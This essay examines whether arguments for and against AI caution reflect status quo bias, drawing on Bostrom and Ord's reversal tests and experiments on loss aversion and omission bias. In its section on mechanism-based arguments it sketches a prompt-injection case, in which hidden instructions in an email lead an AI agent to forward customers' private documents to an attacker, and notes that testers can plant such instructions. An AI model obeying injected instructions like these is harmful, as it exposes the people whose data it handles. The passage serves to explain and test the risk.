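# Testing Arguments For and Against AI Caution for Status Quo Bias

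## Status quo bias and the dispute over AI caution

The dispute over AI caution is about how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence and which uses of it they should hold back. Much of the dispute concerns questions of fact, such as how capable the systems will become and whether people can keep control of them. But part of it concerns the psychology of the people arguing. Some say that fear of AI is mostly fear of change. Others reply that enthusiasts are too fond of novelty to look closely at how AI could do harm. Psychologists call an unjustified preference for the way things are *status quo bias*. Philosophers debating human enhancement (the use of medicine or genetics to raise people's abilities) devised tests to detect it.

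The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a plan for slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. Zuckerberg holds that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely at its own pace, and Huang holds that "the market forces are already there" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

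Commentators also criticize each other's state of mind. The title of Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, accuses opponents of denial. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, grants that anxiety about AI is rational but calls ten days of public alarm "absurd and irresponsible". Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. Wiggins thinks most people would hold off, yet AI development continues even though some people in the field put its risk that high. Wiggins suggests this is because people judge a risk by the emotion it provokes. Criticism of caution predates the current alarm. Nugawela and Sedera (2022), in *Status Quo Bias in Users' Information Systems (IS) Adoption and Continuance Intentions*, quote a 2020 work by Hofmann that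 blames status quo bias for "fuelling irrational attitudes to emergent science and technology".

In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) address the same exchange in the debate over enhancement. Supporters of enhancement suspected their opponents of a bias against the new, and the opponents could respond by accusing them of *progress bias*, the error of judging something better because it is new or counts as progress. These accusations can't settle the debate unless there is a way to test them.

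What to check for status quo bias in an argument about AI depends on what the speaker wants. Someone who argues for a pause or a slowdown wants companies or governments to lower the overall pace of AI development. Someone who argues for acceleration wants them to raise it, perhaps because they think people will die in each year of delay whom AI-designed medicines would have saved. Arguments about deployment concern one system in one place, such as a model that reads scans in a hospital, rather than the overall pace. A person can consistently want faster research and no chatbots in primary schools. Zuckerberg and Huang argued against a coordinated slowdown, which is a weaker position than arguing for acceleration.

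### What the experiments found

Status quo bias is an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. A firm is not biased if it keeps its old software because the new version is worse, or because retraining the staff would cost more than the new version would save. Economists call the one-off cost of moving from one state to another a *transition cost*. Uncertainty can also justify staying put, since people usually know more about what they have than about what they might get.

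To find the bias, an experimenter has to remove the good reasons for keeping the status quo. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave coffee mugs to 76 students, had them fill in a short questionnaire, and then offered each a large Swiss chocolate bar in exchange for the mug. Students only had to hold up a piece of paper to trade, but 89% kept the mug. Another 87 students got the chocolate first and could swap it for a mug, and 90% kept the chocolate. When Knetsch let 55 others choose between the two, 56% took the mug. If possession had made no difference, about 56% of each group should have ended up with a mug, but 89% of the first group and 10% of the second did.

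For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave an unpaid questionnaire to 486 students, mostly in business schools. One question described an inheritance from a great-uncle and offered four investments: shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Each student saw only one version of the question. Some students read that they had inherited cash, while others read that they had inherited a portfolio with much of the money already in one of the four investments, and that the taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant.

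| Investment | Chosen when already held | Chosen when nothing was held | Chosen when another was held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Every option did best when the student already held it. The groups were small, though (19 students inherited the municipal bonds), and only the municipal-bond gap between the first and last columns passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The stronger evidence comes from pooling all the questions of this type. If *N* is the share of people who pick an option when nothing is the status quo, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated the share who pick it when it is the status quo as

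S = 0.17 + 0.83*N*

and the share who pick it when something else is the status quo as 0.83*N*. An option that would split the vote evenly with one rival on neutral terms therefore gets about 59% as the incumbent. Unpopular options gain the most: one that 10% would choose on neutral terms climbs to about 25%. A later replication, *Revisiting status quo bias*, reports the effect in three of four scenarios from the 1988 study.

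*Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (Hartman, Doane and Woo, 1991) studied how Californian households value a reliable electricity supply. One group of customers had much more reliable service than the other, and each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) gives the results. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose their existing combination, and 5.7% chose the less reliable service at a 30% lower rate. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose their existing combination, and 5.8% chose the more reliable service at a 30% higher rate.

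The groups differed little in income and electricity use. But the households were not randomly assigned to their service, and Kahneman and colleagues concede that people with frequent outages may have learned to live with them. If so, part of the preference was sensible. This objection doesn't apply to the portfolio question, because respondents had no time to adapt to a hypothetical inheritance.

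### Why people favour what they have

One contributing cause is *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Kahneman and colleagues put the ratio at about two to one for small or moderate sums of money. A change with gains *G* and losses *L* is an improvement whenever *G* is larger than *L*, but a person who counts losses double will accept it only when *G* is larger than 2*L*, and so will turn down every improvement whose gains fall between *L* and 2*L*.

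Loss aversion applies to whatever people regard as a loss, so the way a choice is described can change what they choose. Bostrom and Ord describe a well-known experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were worded as lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but only 22% preferred the certain outcome when the same options were worded as deaths. Advocates on both sides of the AI dispute can exploit this effect. A cure postponed by a slowdown sounds like a forgone gain, while a job taken by AI sounds like a loss, but an advocate can easily redescribe the postponed cure as deaths. Loss aversion can't fully explain status quo bias, however, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the bias in questions that weren't worded as gains or losses, such as the choice of a car's colour.

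*Omission bias* is another cause. People with this bias would rather accept a harm from doing nothing than a smaller harm from acting. In most experiments, keeping the status quo means doing nothing, so the two biases are hard to separate. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases*, separated them with stories in which things change unless somebody acts. Their subjects still preferred inaction, even though it now led to change. Ritov and Baron concluded that omission bias causes at least part of what had looked like status quo bias.

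A finding that people are biased towards the status quo does not by itself show which side of the AI dispute the bias helps, because AI development is a change that continues unless somebody intervenes. Attachment to the present state of the world would favour a pause. Reluctance to act would favour letting the labs carry on when a government is deciding whether to impose a pause, but it would favour caution when a lab is deciding whether to release a model, since the release is the act.

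Knetsch's students may not have made a mistake, because the *endowment effect*, the extra value people put on a thing once they own it, need not be an error. Bostrom and Ord suggest that the students may have grown attached to their mugs, and it is sensible to keep an object out of attachment. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which students who had received a pen were far more likely than others to choose it over chocolate (56% against 24%), but did not rate pens as more attractive. They seem to have kept the pen to avoid the pain of giving it up, which may also be reasonable.

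Bostrom and Ord point out that an ethical judgment about what would be best for everyone has to do more than report personal preferences. People's distress at a change counts, but as one harm to be weighed with the other consequences. If someone would grieve for the profession of human translation, that grief counts against machine translation, but it does not by itself show that machine translation would make the world worse overall.

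### Preferring the present and expecting it to last

Bostrom and Ord distinguish uncertainty about the consequences of a large change from uncertainty about whether those consequences are good, which can remain even when the consequences are known. Bias can affect either judgment, making the future seem more like the present than the evidence warrants or making the present seem better than it is. Only the bias in evaluation is status quo bias in the strict sense, because a person can wrongly expect the present to last without preferring it.

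In the AI dispute, the two errors tend to push in opposite directions. Someone who overrates the present will find a world full of AI less attractive than it would really be and lean towards caution, while someone who expects little to change will see no need for caution. Many of the worst fears concern *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, and anyone who assumes that AI will stay roughly as capable as it is now can dismiss them without examining the argument. Amodei's case can be dismissed in this way because it relies on the speed of progress. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he calls that growth a warning sign.

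Recent forecasts suggest how common the predictive error is. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematics problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that by the end of 2026 models would score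 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but they had reached 94% by September.

So much error in one direction is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the forecasters all faced the same surprise. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would hold, so many of Todd's own forecasts sat halfway between the faster and slower trends. That hedge was reasonable, even though it turned out to be wrong. Todd also admits to misreading how scores climb on such benchmarks, but that was a technical mistake. Most forecasters also expected continuity in the economy, with no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

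Other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts with that year's results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where forecasts were 20 points too low. Expecting continuity can also be a reasoned position. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for it at length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" in their sense. They may be wrong, but showing that requires evidence about AI rather than a diagnosis of their psychology.

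### Novelty aversion and mechanism-based arguments

Most people who say that fear of AI is fear of change mean *novelty aversion*, which is slightly different from status quo bias. Novelty aversion is judging something worse because it is new or unfamiliar, whatever its effects. The psychological tendencies that Nugawela and Sedera list include "existence bias", the habit of treating what exists as good, and the "mere exposure effect", the habit of liking what one meets often. Status quo bias and novelty aversion usually occur together, but not always. A chatbot that an office installed last week is already the status quo there, and the staff may still dislike it because it is unfamiliar.

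Suppose a patient objects to an AI system reading a chest scan because a machine has never done this job. The patient is told that the system misses fewer tumours than the radiologist and that a doctor will check every result, believes both claims, and still objects just as strongly. This is novelty aversion, because no fact about the system's effects would change the patient's mind.

A *mechanism-based argument* names the causal steps from an action to a harm or benefit, so that each step can be checked. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its customers' email. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions, and the agent mistakes them for the customer's own and forwards private documents to the attacker. Testers can plant such instructions themselves. If the agent ignores them, the argument fails at that step, and whoever is making it ought to drop or repair it. Zuckerberg's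 argument against a coordinated slowdown has the same form but ends in a benefit. He argues that harm exposes a company to "significant liability", and that the prospect of paying makes the company careful. One can check whether courts impose such liability and whether it is large enough to change what a company does.

It is often hard to tell whether an argument for AI caution reflects status quo bias. New technologies are often riskier because nobody has yet found their faults, so unfamiliarity can be evidence of risk. Someone who simply recoils from AI may later find a plausible explanation of how it could cause harm, and someone with a sound worry may be able to express it only as unease. Either might say, "We have never had anything like this before." The best-known candidate for a test to tell them apart is Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, which starts by asking someone who opposes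 a change in one direction whether a change in the other direction would be good.

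## How to run the reversal test and the double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord built both of their tests around one example. Suppose scientists find a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence by genetic engineering. Many people think the long-term consequences would not be good on balance. Some worry that smarter people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons, and others worry that the rich would buy the treatment and leave everyone else behind. Nobody can calculate these consequences, so people have to judge them partly by intuition, which status quo bias may distort. Bostrom and Ord test only judgments about consequences. They set aside moral rules that would hold whatever the consequences, such as a flat prohibition on altering embryos.

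### The reversal test

People can run the test on somebody else's argument or on their own.

1. Name the *parameter*, which is the quantity that the proposal would raise or lower. Here it is the average level of human intelligence.
2. Ask whether a small increase would have bad consequences overall. If the person says no, there is no objection to test.
3. Ask whether a small decrease would have good consequences overall. Someone who says yes passes, because they also want the parameter to move and only disagree about the direction. Bostrom and Ord expect almost everyone to say no, since few people would welcome a pill that made the population slightly less intelligent.
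4. If the person rejects both changes, ask why no change to the parameter would improve matters.
5. Judge the reason. If the person can't give a good one, suspect status quo bias.

Failing the test gives reason to suspect that status quo bias produced a person's original judgment about enhancement, but the judgment may still be right.

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) illustrates the reversal test with a speed limit. Suppose officials propose raising the limit from 60 to 70 miles per hour and most people object. If they would also object to lowering it to 50, they should be able to explain what is so good about 60. The blog admits that this looks banal, because people should be able to justify their beliefs anyway. Normally, though, the person who proposes a change has to make the case for it, and defenders of the present arrangement only have to find fault. Once the proposer has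 offered some reason for the change, the reversal test shifts the burden of proof to anyone who rejects change in both directions.

Bostrom and Ord found a real case in *Beyond Therapy*, a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The council feared that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, and wondered whether medicine had already extended life too far. It then said that it did not want shorter lives and did not consider the present lifespan ideal. A tester would ask for an explanation at that point, but the council dropped the subject after remarking that maximum lifespan had hardly changed in a century.

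The philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the test. He opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks it is good for parents to be "open to the unbidden", and he seems to believe that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. If so, he isn't defending the present level of parental influence.

The reversal test keeps the status quo fixed and reverses only the direction of the change. It is easy to confuse with another exercise, which swaps the status quo and the alternative. The EA Forum entry on the test gives an example of this swap, in which a person thinking of moving to a new city imagines already living there and considers whether to move back.

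### Why the present value is rarely the best one

A graph can show how the overall value of the consequences changes with the level of intelligence. A *local optimum* is a peak on this graph, a level from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. Someone who rejects both an increase and a decrease seems to believe that humanity is at a peak. But a curve usually has only a few peaks, and from most points a small step in one direction leads upwards. Unless someone can explain why the present level should be a peak, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were one.

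It is possible to put numbers on the coincidence in a simple case. Suppose the parameter can take any value *x* from 0 to 100, and there is one peak, at *m*, with the value of the consequences falling away on both sides:

V(*x*) = −(*x* − *m*)²

A step up of size *d* makes things worse only if *x* is greater than *m* − *d*/2, and a step down of the same size makes things worse only if *x* is less than *m* + *d*/2. So both steps make things worse only if *x* is within *d*/2 of the peak. If *x* is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and the peak isn't near either end, the chance of this is *d* in 100. That is 1% for a step of 1 and 20% for a step of 20.

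The size of the change therefore matters. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large. Someone could reasonably think, for example, that people would be worse off with either half or double their present intelligence. A tester should ask about small changes where possible, and should expect less from the test when the actual proposal is drastic.

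The calculation also assumes that nothing has steered the parameter towards its peak. That is doubtful for a speed limit that officials have adjusted for decades in response to accidents and complaints about delays. Bostrom and Ord notice that their tests seem to change fewer minds about economic policy than about human enhancement. They suggest that people may be less biased about economic policy because they have more experience of changes in it. Another possibility is that governments revise taxes and benefits so often that some are already close to a peak.

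### Four ways to answer the challenge

Bostrom and Ord consider four answers an opponent of enhancement could give at step 4. They accept that each can be a good answer for some parameters, but argue that none succeeds for intelligence.

An opponent might appeal to evolution. For example, it would be sensible to object to making the human heart either larger or smaller relative to the body, because natural selection would have eliminated a ratio that worked badly. This answer succeeds only if the trait does the same job now as it did for our Pleistocene ancestors, with the same trade-offs. Evolution must also have had time to find the best value, and what helped people reproduce must be what makes their lives go well.

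Heart size probably meets these conditions, but intelligence doesn't. Hunter-gatherers had no use for literacy or for concentrating on an abstract problem for hours. A larger brain burns more energy, which mattered when food was scarce, and the birth canal limited the size of a baby's head before surgeons could perform caesareans. Natural selection may also have failed to produce improvements that need several mutations and do harm until all are in place. And it favours traits that spread genes, which can include cruelty and cheating.

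A second kind of answer appeals to transition costs. It succeeds if the one-off cost of a change exceeds all the later benefits combined, even if the parameter's current value isn't the best one. Few people doubt that metric units are better than the ones Americans use, but it is unclear whether the United States should switch, because switching could cost more than it would ever save. For intelligence, the costs might include rewriting school curricula and redesigning games that had become too easy. Bostrom and Ord think these costs are trivial compared with a permanent gain, and point out that schools already rewrite curricula for all sorts of minor reasons.

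The opponent might also appeal to risk. On the podcast Bioethics Bites, Bostrom compares this to sitting on a cliff in the dark. Staying put can be wise even for someone who is sure that some direction is safe, since a step in the wrong direction would be fatal. Suppose an increase in some parameter has a 90% chance of a gain worth 10 and a 10% chance of a loss worth 100. The expected result is 9 − 10 = −1, so the increase is a bad bet even though it would probably turn out well. If a decrease would certainly do harm, rejecting both makes sense.

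Uncertainty alone doesn't justify this answer, because unforeseen consequences can be good as well as bad. The opponent has to argue that the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe might have foreseen better hunting, but could hardly have imagined music or literature. Greater intelligence might also reduce other dangers, such as pandemics, so even someone who cares only about risk has to count the risks of forgoing it as well as the risks of gaining it.

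The fourth answer depends on a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On such a view, we have no reason to create smarter people instead of others just because the smarter people would have better lives. The answer has most force when an enhancement would create new people, or would change existing people so radically that they became someone else. It has little force against a modest enhancement of people who are already alive. Nobody thinks it would be harmless to eat lead paint and lose a few points of intelligence, so a person who sees no benefit in gaining a few points still has to explain why. Even if an enhancement would create new people, those alive now might benefit from a more capable younger generation that cared for them in old age and found more cures. Bostrom and Ord add that children change profoundly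 as their minds grow, and nobody considers this bad for them.

### The double reversal test

People rely on intuition again when they weigh transition costs or risks against benefits, and status quo bias may again affect their judgment. Bostrom and Ord therefore devised the *double reversal test*, in which the tester asks whether someone would offset an outside shock to a parameter, and then whether they would undo the offset once the shock ends. Their story of a poisoned water supply shows how it works. The scores below are only meant to make the steps easier to follow.

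1. Start with someone who thinks that raising and lowering average intelligence would both be bad. Call the present average 100.
2. Imagine that a poison enters the water supply. Nobody can remove it, there is no other source of water, and the resulting brain damage will lower the average to 95.
3. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently adds five points. Ask whether people should take it. If the person says yes, the average stays at 100.
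4. Many years later the poison is about to disappear. People's brains will recover, the therapy will keep working, and the average will rise to 105. Ask whether people should prevent the rise, perhaps by pouring more poison into the water or by having brain surgery.
5. If the person says no, they have judged it better to let the average reach 105. Ask why it would then be bad to reach 105 by giving the therapy to people whose water was never poisoned.

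Nearly everyone would take the therapy, and Bostrom and Ord call it absurd to put poison back in the water. They conclude that if a person would take the therapy and then leave the rise alone, those two judgments make a strong prima facie case for enhancement itself, whereas a failed reversal test only makes the objector's reasoning suspect.

The story separates two meanings of "status quo", which Philosophical Disquisitions calls the "average value" and "default position" conceptions. In the first sense, the status quo is the present level of the parameter, here an average intelligence of 100. In the second, it is whatever happens if nobody intervenes. People act to keep the average at 100 when the poison arrives, but when the poison disappears and keeping the average at 100 would again require action, they prefer to do nothing. If 100 were the best level, it would be worth preventing a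 rise as well as a fall. Somebody who would prevent only the fall does not seem to believe that 100 is best, even if they first told the tester that it was.

Bostrom and Ord believe that the double reversal test already accounts for the four answers to the reversal test. A person deciding whether to stop the rise has to consider everything that would follow from a smarter population. They would have a reason to stop it if evolution had made 100 the best level, if adjusting to a smarter population would be too disruptive, if living among smarter people would be dangerous, or if existing people would lose something by becoming different. A person who lets the average reach 105 has implicitly decided that none of these considerations outweighs the benefits.

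One could still object that the two routes to 105 have different consequences. People may have got used to the idea of the therapy by the time the poison disappears, but Bostrom and Ord doubt that this would make much difference. Another objection is that direct enhancement might set a dangerous precedent. In reply, they imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and then a rise in intelligence when the poison clears. The population ends up far more intelligent than it is now, yet it is hard to find a stage at which people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison.

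Christian Weidemann raises a more practical difficulty in *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics* (2009). He accepts that the double reversal test is sometimes useful but thinks it can obscure the practical question, which for many enhancements may be whether the benefits are worth the transition costs.

Simple algebra shows how the double test can go wrong here. Let *C* be the total burden of the therapy, including its risks. Let *L* be the harm of falling from 100 to 95, and *G* the benefit of rising from 100 to 105, minus whatever society spends on adjusting to the rise. While the water is poisoned, the therapy is worth having if *L* is greater than *C*. Once the poison clears, people have already borne *C*, so they should welcome the rise as long as *G* is greater than zero. In a world without poison, the therapy is worth having only if *G* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 10, *C* is 6 and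 *G* is 4, a person can consistently take the therapy in the emergency, welcome the later rise and reject the enhancement in a world without poison.

Bostrom and Ord could reply that they assumed a safe and affordable therapy, which makes *C* small. They could add that a small rise should do about as much good as a small fall would do harm, unless the present level is close to an optimum, so if *L* is greater than *C*, *G* probably is too. This is a good defence of their own example. It is much weaker for a real proposal that would be expensive or dangerous to carry out, so Weidemann's objection stands in those cases.

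The refusal to put poison back in the water might also come from omission bias, the reluctance to act that Ritov and Baron found in their experiments, or from horror at the method. A tester can check for this by changing the story so that the poison will stay forever unless somebody switches on a new filter, which will raise the average to 105. Most people would presumably switch it on, even though the rise now requires action. If so, reluctance to act doesn't explain their preference for 105.

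### Where Bostrom and Ord limit their tests

The tests don't favour every enhancement. Bostrom and Ord consider a treatment that would make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, vehicles and doorways suit people of the present height, so the change would cost something and bring no obvious benefit. If average height were about to fall, it might be worth giving people growth hormone to prevent this, and it might be worth stopping the hormone once the threat had passed so that people did not become taller. Someone who gives these answers has defended the present height against both a decrease and an increase, so the double test provides no reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord admit that the example is artificial, because in reality people have grown taller thanks to better nutrition, which is welcome.

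Objections about equality are harder to handle. If only the wealthy could afford the enhancement, Bostrom and Ord would ask an objector whether it would be good for the wealthy to suffer slight brain damage, since that would reduce inequality. An objector who says no has to explain why the present intelligence of the wealthy is best. An objector who says yes has to consider whether it would have been better if nobody had learned to read in the centuries when only elites went to school.

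This reasoning works for people who are already privileged, because raising their intelligence would increase inequality and lowering it would reduce inequality. It doesn't work for a person whose welfare is exactly average, because making that person better or worse off creates a gap between them and everyone else. Equality is then at a local optimum, so someone who objects to both changes on grounds of equality has given a genuine reason, though the benefits of the enhancement may outweigh it.

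The tests apply only to a parameter that can go up or down by degrees, and they can't settle whether an action is wrong in itself. If an opponent says that the living have no right to design the unborn, a tester can examine any claims the opponent also makes about consequences, but not the claim about rights.

### Objections to the burden of proof

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false dichotomy in which one must either believe that human nature is already at its best or endorse cognitive enhancement. Careless users of the reversal test sometimes argue like this. But Bostrom and Ord allow an opponent to reject enhancement because of transition costs or risk, without believing that the present level of cognitive ability is ideal. Nordmann concedes that the charge does not straightforwardly apply to the double reversal test.

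Nordmann's complaint about the burden of proof is harder to dismiss. People who want governments to act on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real. Nordmann argues that Bostrom and Ord do the opposite and demand a justification from people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future. The comparison is fair where the dispute is about whether a technology will arrive at all, because the reversal test doesn't address that question. Bostrom and Ord suppose that a safe treatment exists. Once both sides have accepted that for the sake of argument and the proposer has given a reason to use the treatment, it is reasonable to expect the opponent to give a reason too.

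Nordmann also denies that a human being is a collection of parameters that one can optimise separately. In *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, Birch (2008), whom Bostrom and Ord had quoted as an opponent of enhancement, similarly doubts that intelligence lies on a single continuous scale. Bostrom and Ord had said that they did not assume such a scale and that a tester could ask about memory or verbal fluency instead. Asking about a single ability helps only if people can change it without affecting the others. If a drug sharpened concentration but made people less inventive, someone might object to it for that reason without having a view about the best level of concentration.

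Birch also argues that an increase and a decrease can be bad for different reasons. Enhancement might threaten equality, for example, while deliberately impairing people would threaten justice. This is true, but it is a weak objection. A speed limit can have a best value because driving too fast kills people and driving too slowly wastes their time. An opponent who names a separate harm on each side has begun to answer the reversal test, but still has to show that each harm outweighs the benefit of moving in that direction.

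Birch's better point is that Bostrom and Ord treat the status quo as a fixed position on a scale, although people and societies change all the time. A tester who describes it as a single number may therefore be asking the opponent to defend something nobody could preserve. Birch adds that people may value intelligence because present society happens to reward it. If so, supporters of enhancement can also be biased towards the status quo.

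### Attempts that backfire

Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their account of the reversal test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. Clarke also argues that opponents can meet that burden in a way Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose.

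When Bostrom and Ord ask about raising intelligence, they assume the intervention succeeds. But people never choose between levels of intelligence directly. They choose whether to try an intervention that may fail, so anyone testing a real proposal should ask about the attempt.

This allows an answer that is missing from Bostrom and Ord's list. *Backfiring* is when an attempt to change a parameter fails and leaves things worse than before. Suppose an opponent agrees that a more intelligent population would be better off, but expects that any gene therapy to raise intelligence would damage people's memories. They also oppose attempts to lower intelligence, because those would do harm if they succeeded. They therefore reject both attempts without believing that the current level of intelligence is best. An attempt to slow AI development could also backfire, for instance by giving the lead to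 less careful companies.

Backfiring is easy to confuse with the argument from risk. When Bostrom and Ord discuss risk, they assume that intelligence rises, and the doubt is whether the new level would be better or worse than the old one. An opponent who fears backfiring doubts that the attempt would produce the new level.

The burden of proof may also need adjusting. As Bostrom and Ord word the test, the opponent must explain why changing the parameter cannot improve our position, which hardly anyone could show about any parameter. A lighter standard would require the opponent to show only that a change is more likely to harm than to help. With both revisions, a tester would ask whether an attempt to raise intelligence is more likely to make things worse than better, ask the same about an attempt to lower it, and expect reasons from anyone who answers yes to both.

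Lightening the burden is fair, but an opponent who shows only that an attempt will probably fail has not shown that it is a bad idea. The opponent must also weigh the size of the possible gains and losses, as Bostrom and Ord do in their treatment of risk. For example, an attempt with a 60% chance of losing 1 and a 40% chance of gaining 10 is more likely to harm than to help, yet its expected result is a gain of 3.4.

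Even a test revised in this way cannot settle a dispute between people with opposing intuitions about risk. One person may feel that scientists can manage genetic engineering, while another feels that tampering with anything so complex is bound to go wrong. The second person can give that feeling as the reason for rejecting both attempts. The first can call it status quo bias only by assuming that the attempts aren't that dangerous, which is what they disagree about.

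Bostrom and Ord could reply that they stipulated a medically safe treatment. This rules out medical backfiring, but it limits their conclusion to treatments that both sides accept as safe, and many opponents of real proposals would dispute their safety. They could also say that status quo bias distorts exactly this sort of intuition about risk. Philosophical Disquisitions makes the same point, arguing that people estimate risks badly and tend to exaggerate the costs of change. But if people estimate risks badly, there is reason to doubt the supporter's confidence too.

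Their best reply uses the poisoned water case. An opponent who expected the gene therapy to do more harm than the poison would refuse it even in the emergency, so an opponent who would take it can't think it is that dangerous. This narrows the disagreement without ending it, because people may reasonably accept a risk to escape brain damage that they would not accept for an improvement. In the earlier algebra, taking the therapy shows that *C* is less than *L*, but the dispute is about whether *C* is less than *G*.

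On Bioethics Bites, Bostrom admitted that he didn't know why people have status quo bias, and said he would be much more confident about all of these arguments if he did. People's reluctance to change things is a rough guide to the danger of backfiring if it exists because attempts to change complicated things have so often gone wrong, but a much weaker one if it is only a side effect of weighing losses more heavily than gains. Nebel (2015) argues in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value* that the bias is sometimes fully rational. When an opponent simply feels that an attempt will backfire, a tester will usually learn more by finding out how similar attempts have gone than by repeating the reversal question.

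## Other checks from the human enhancement debate

Two years after publishing the reversal test, Bostrom returned to the fear that enhancement will backfire. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, he and Sandberg (2008) treat this fear as partly sensible and propose a way to tell when it is justified. Other philosophers in the debate use different checks, some of which detect enthusiasm for the new rather than resistance to it. People can apply all these checks to arguments about AI, though nobody designed them for that.

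### Why has it not happened already?

Bostrom and Sandberg agree that we have reason to be wary of tampering with the human body. Nobody fully understands how it works, and doctors often damage it when they are only trying to repair it. By one estimate, medical treatment causes 2 to 4% of all deaths in the United States. Improving a healthy body should be harder still. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore ask anyone who proposes an enhancement why, if it would be an improvement, we have not already evolved to be that way. They call this question the *evolutionary optimality challenge*.

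The challenge places the burden of proof on the supporter of a change, whereas the reversal test places it on the opponent. A supporter can give three kinds of good answer, all of which Bostrom and Ord had used in a simpler form when they discussed intelligence:

- **Changed trade-offs.** People now live in a different environment from the one they evolved in. Fast blood clotting saved lives when wounds were common. Wounds are now rarer and dangerous clots matter more, so some people benefit from taking low-dose aspirin.
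- **Different goals.** Evolution favours whatever spreads genes, which may not be what people value. Suppose a drug made people more compassionate. Evolution could presumably have produced a similar substance, but a very compassionate ancestor might have spared enemies who later came back. That was bad for the ancestor's chances of reproducing, but society may welcome more mercy today.
- **Limits on what evolution could reach.** Evolution can't build a titanium skeleton, and it can get stuck at a local optimum. People might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so natural selection can't shrink it away by small steps.

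Evolution is also slow. In a simple model, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* takes about 9.2/*s* generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. A mutation with a 0.1% advantage takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, while one with a 10% advantage takes 92 generations. A useful trait may be missing only because it hasn't had time to spread.

A supporter passes this check by explaining why people lack the trait even though it would be good for them. The enhancement may still fail, because people may lack the trait for a second reason that nobody has thought of. If the supporter understands why the trait is missing and none of the three answers applies, Bostrom and Sandberg expect the attempt to fail or backfire. If nobody knows why it is missing, they advise great caution unless there is other evidence, such as long experience with the treatment. For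 example, if sleep only saved energy, people taking drugs to stay awake would just need to eat more, but sleep has other functions that scientists don't fully understand.

Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu argue in *Normal Human Variation* that evolution and social pressure operate largely independently of our values, so we have some reason to raise or lower most traits. We can have such a reason even if most attempts to change these traits would go wrong.

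### Markets and institutions in place of evolution

People have applied the challenge outside medicine. A forum post, *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, applies it to methods for thinking more clearly. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the original paper, compares it to G. K. Chesterton's advice about a fence across a road. A reformer who can't see the use of the fence should find out why somebody put it there before removing it. Chesterton was writing about laws and institutions, so the comparison extends easily to the deployment of AI. A tester would ask why, if this use of AI would be so good, organisations don't already work that way.

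Nearly every supporter can reply that nobody could build the system until recently, and this is often a good answer. A hospital that never translated its leaflets into forty languages may have been unable to afford the translators, and AI has removed most of that cost. But Bostrom and Sandberg warn that a limit on evolution counts only if it ruled out the trait itself, rather than just one way of producing it.

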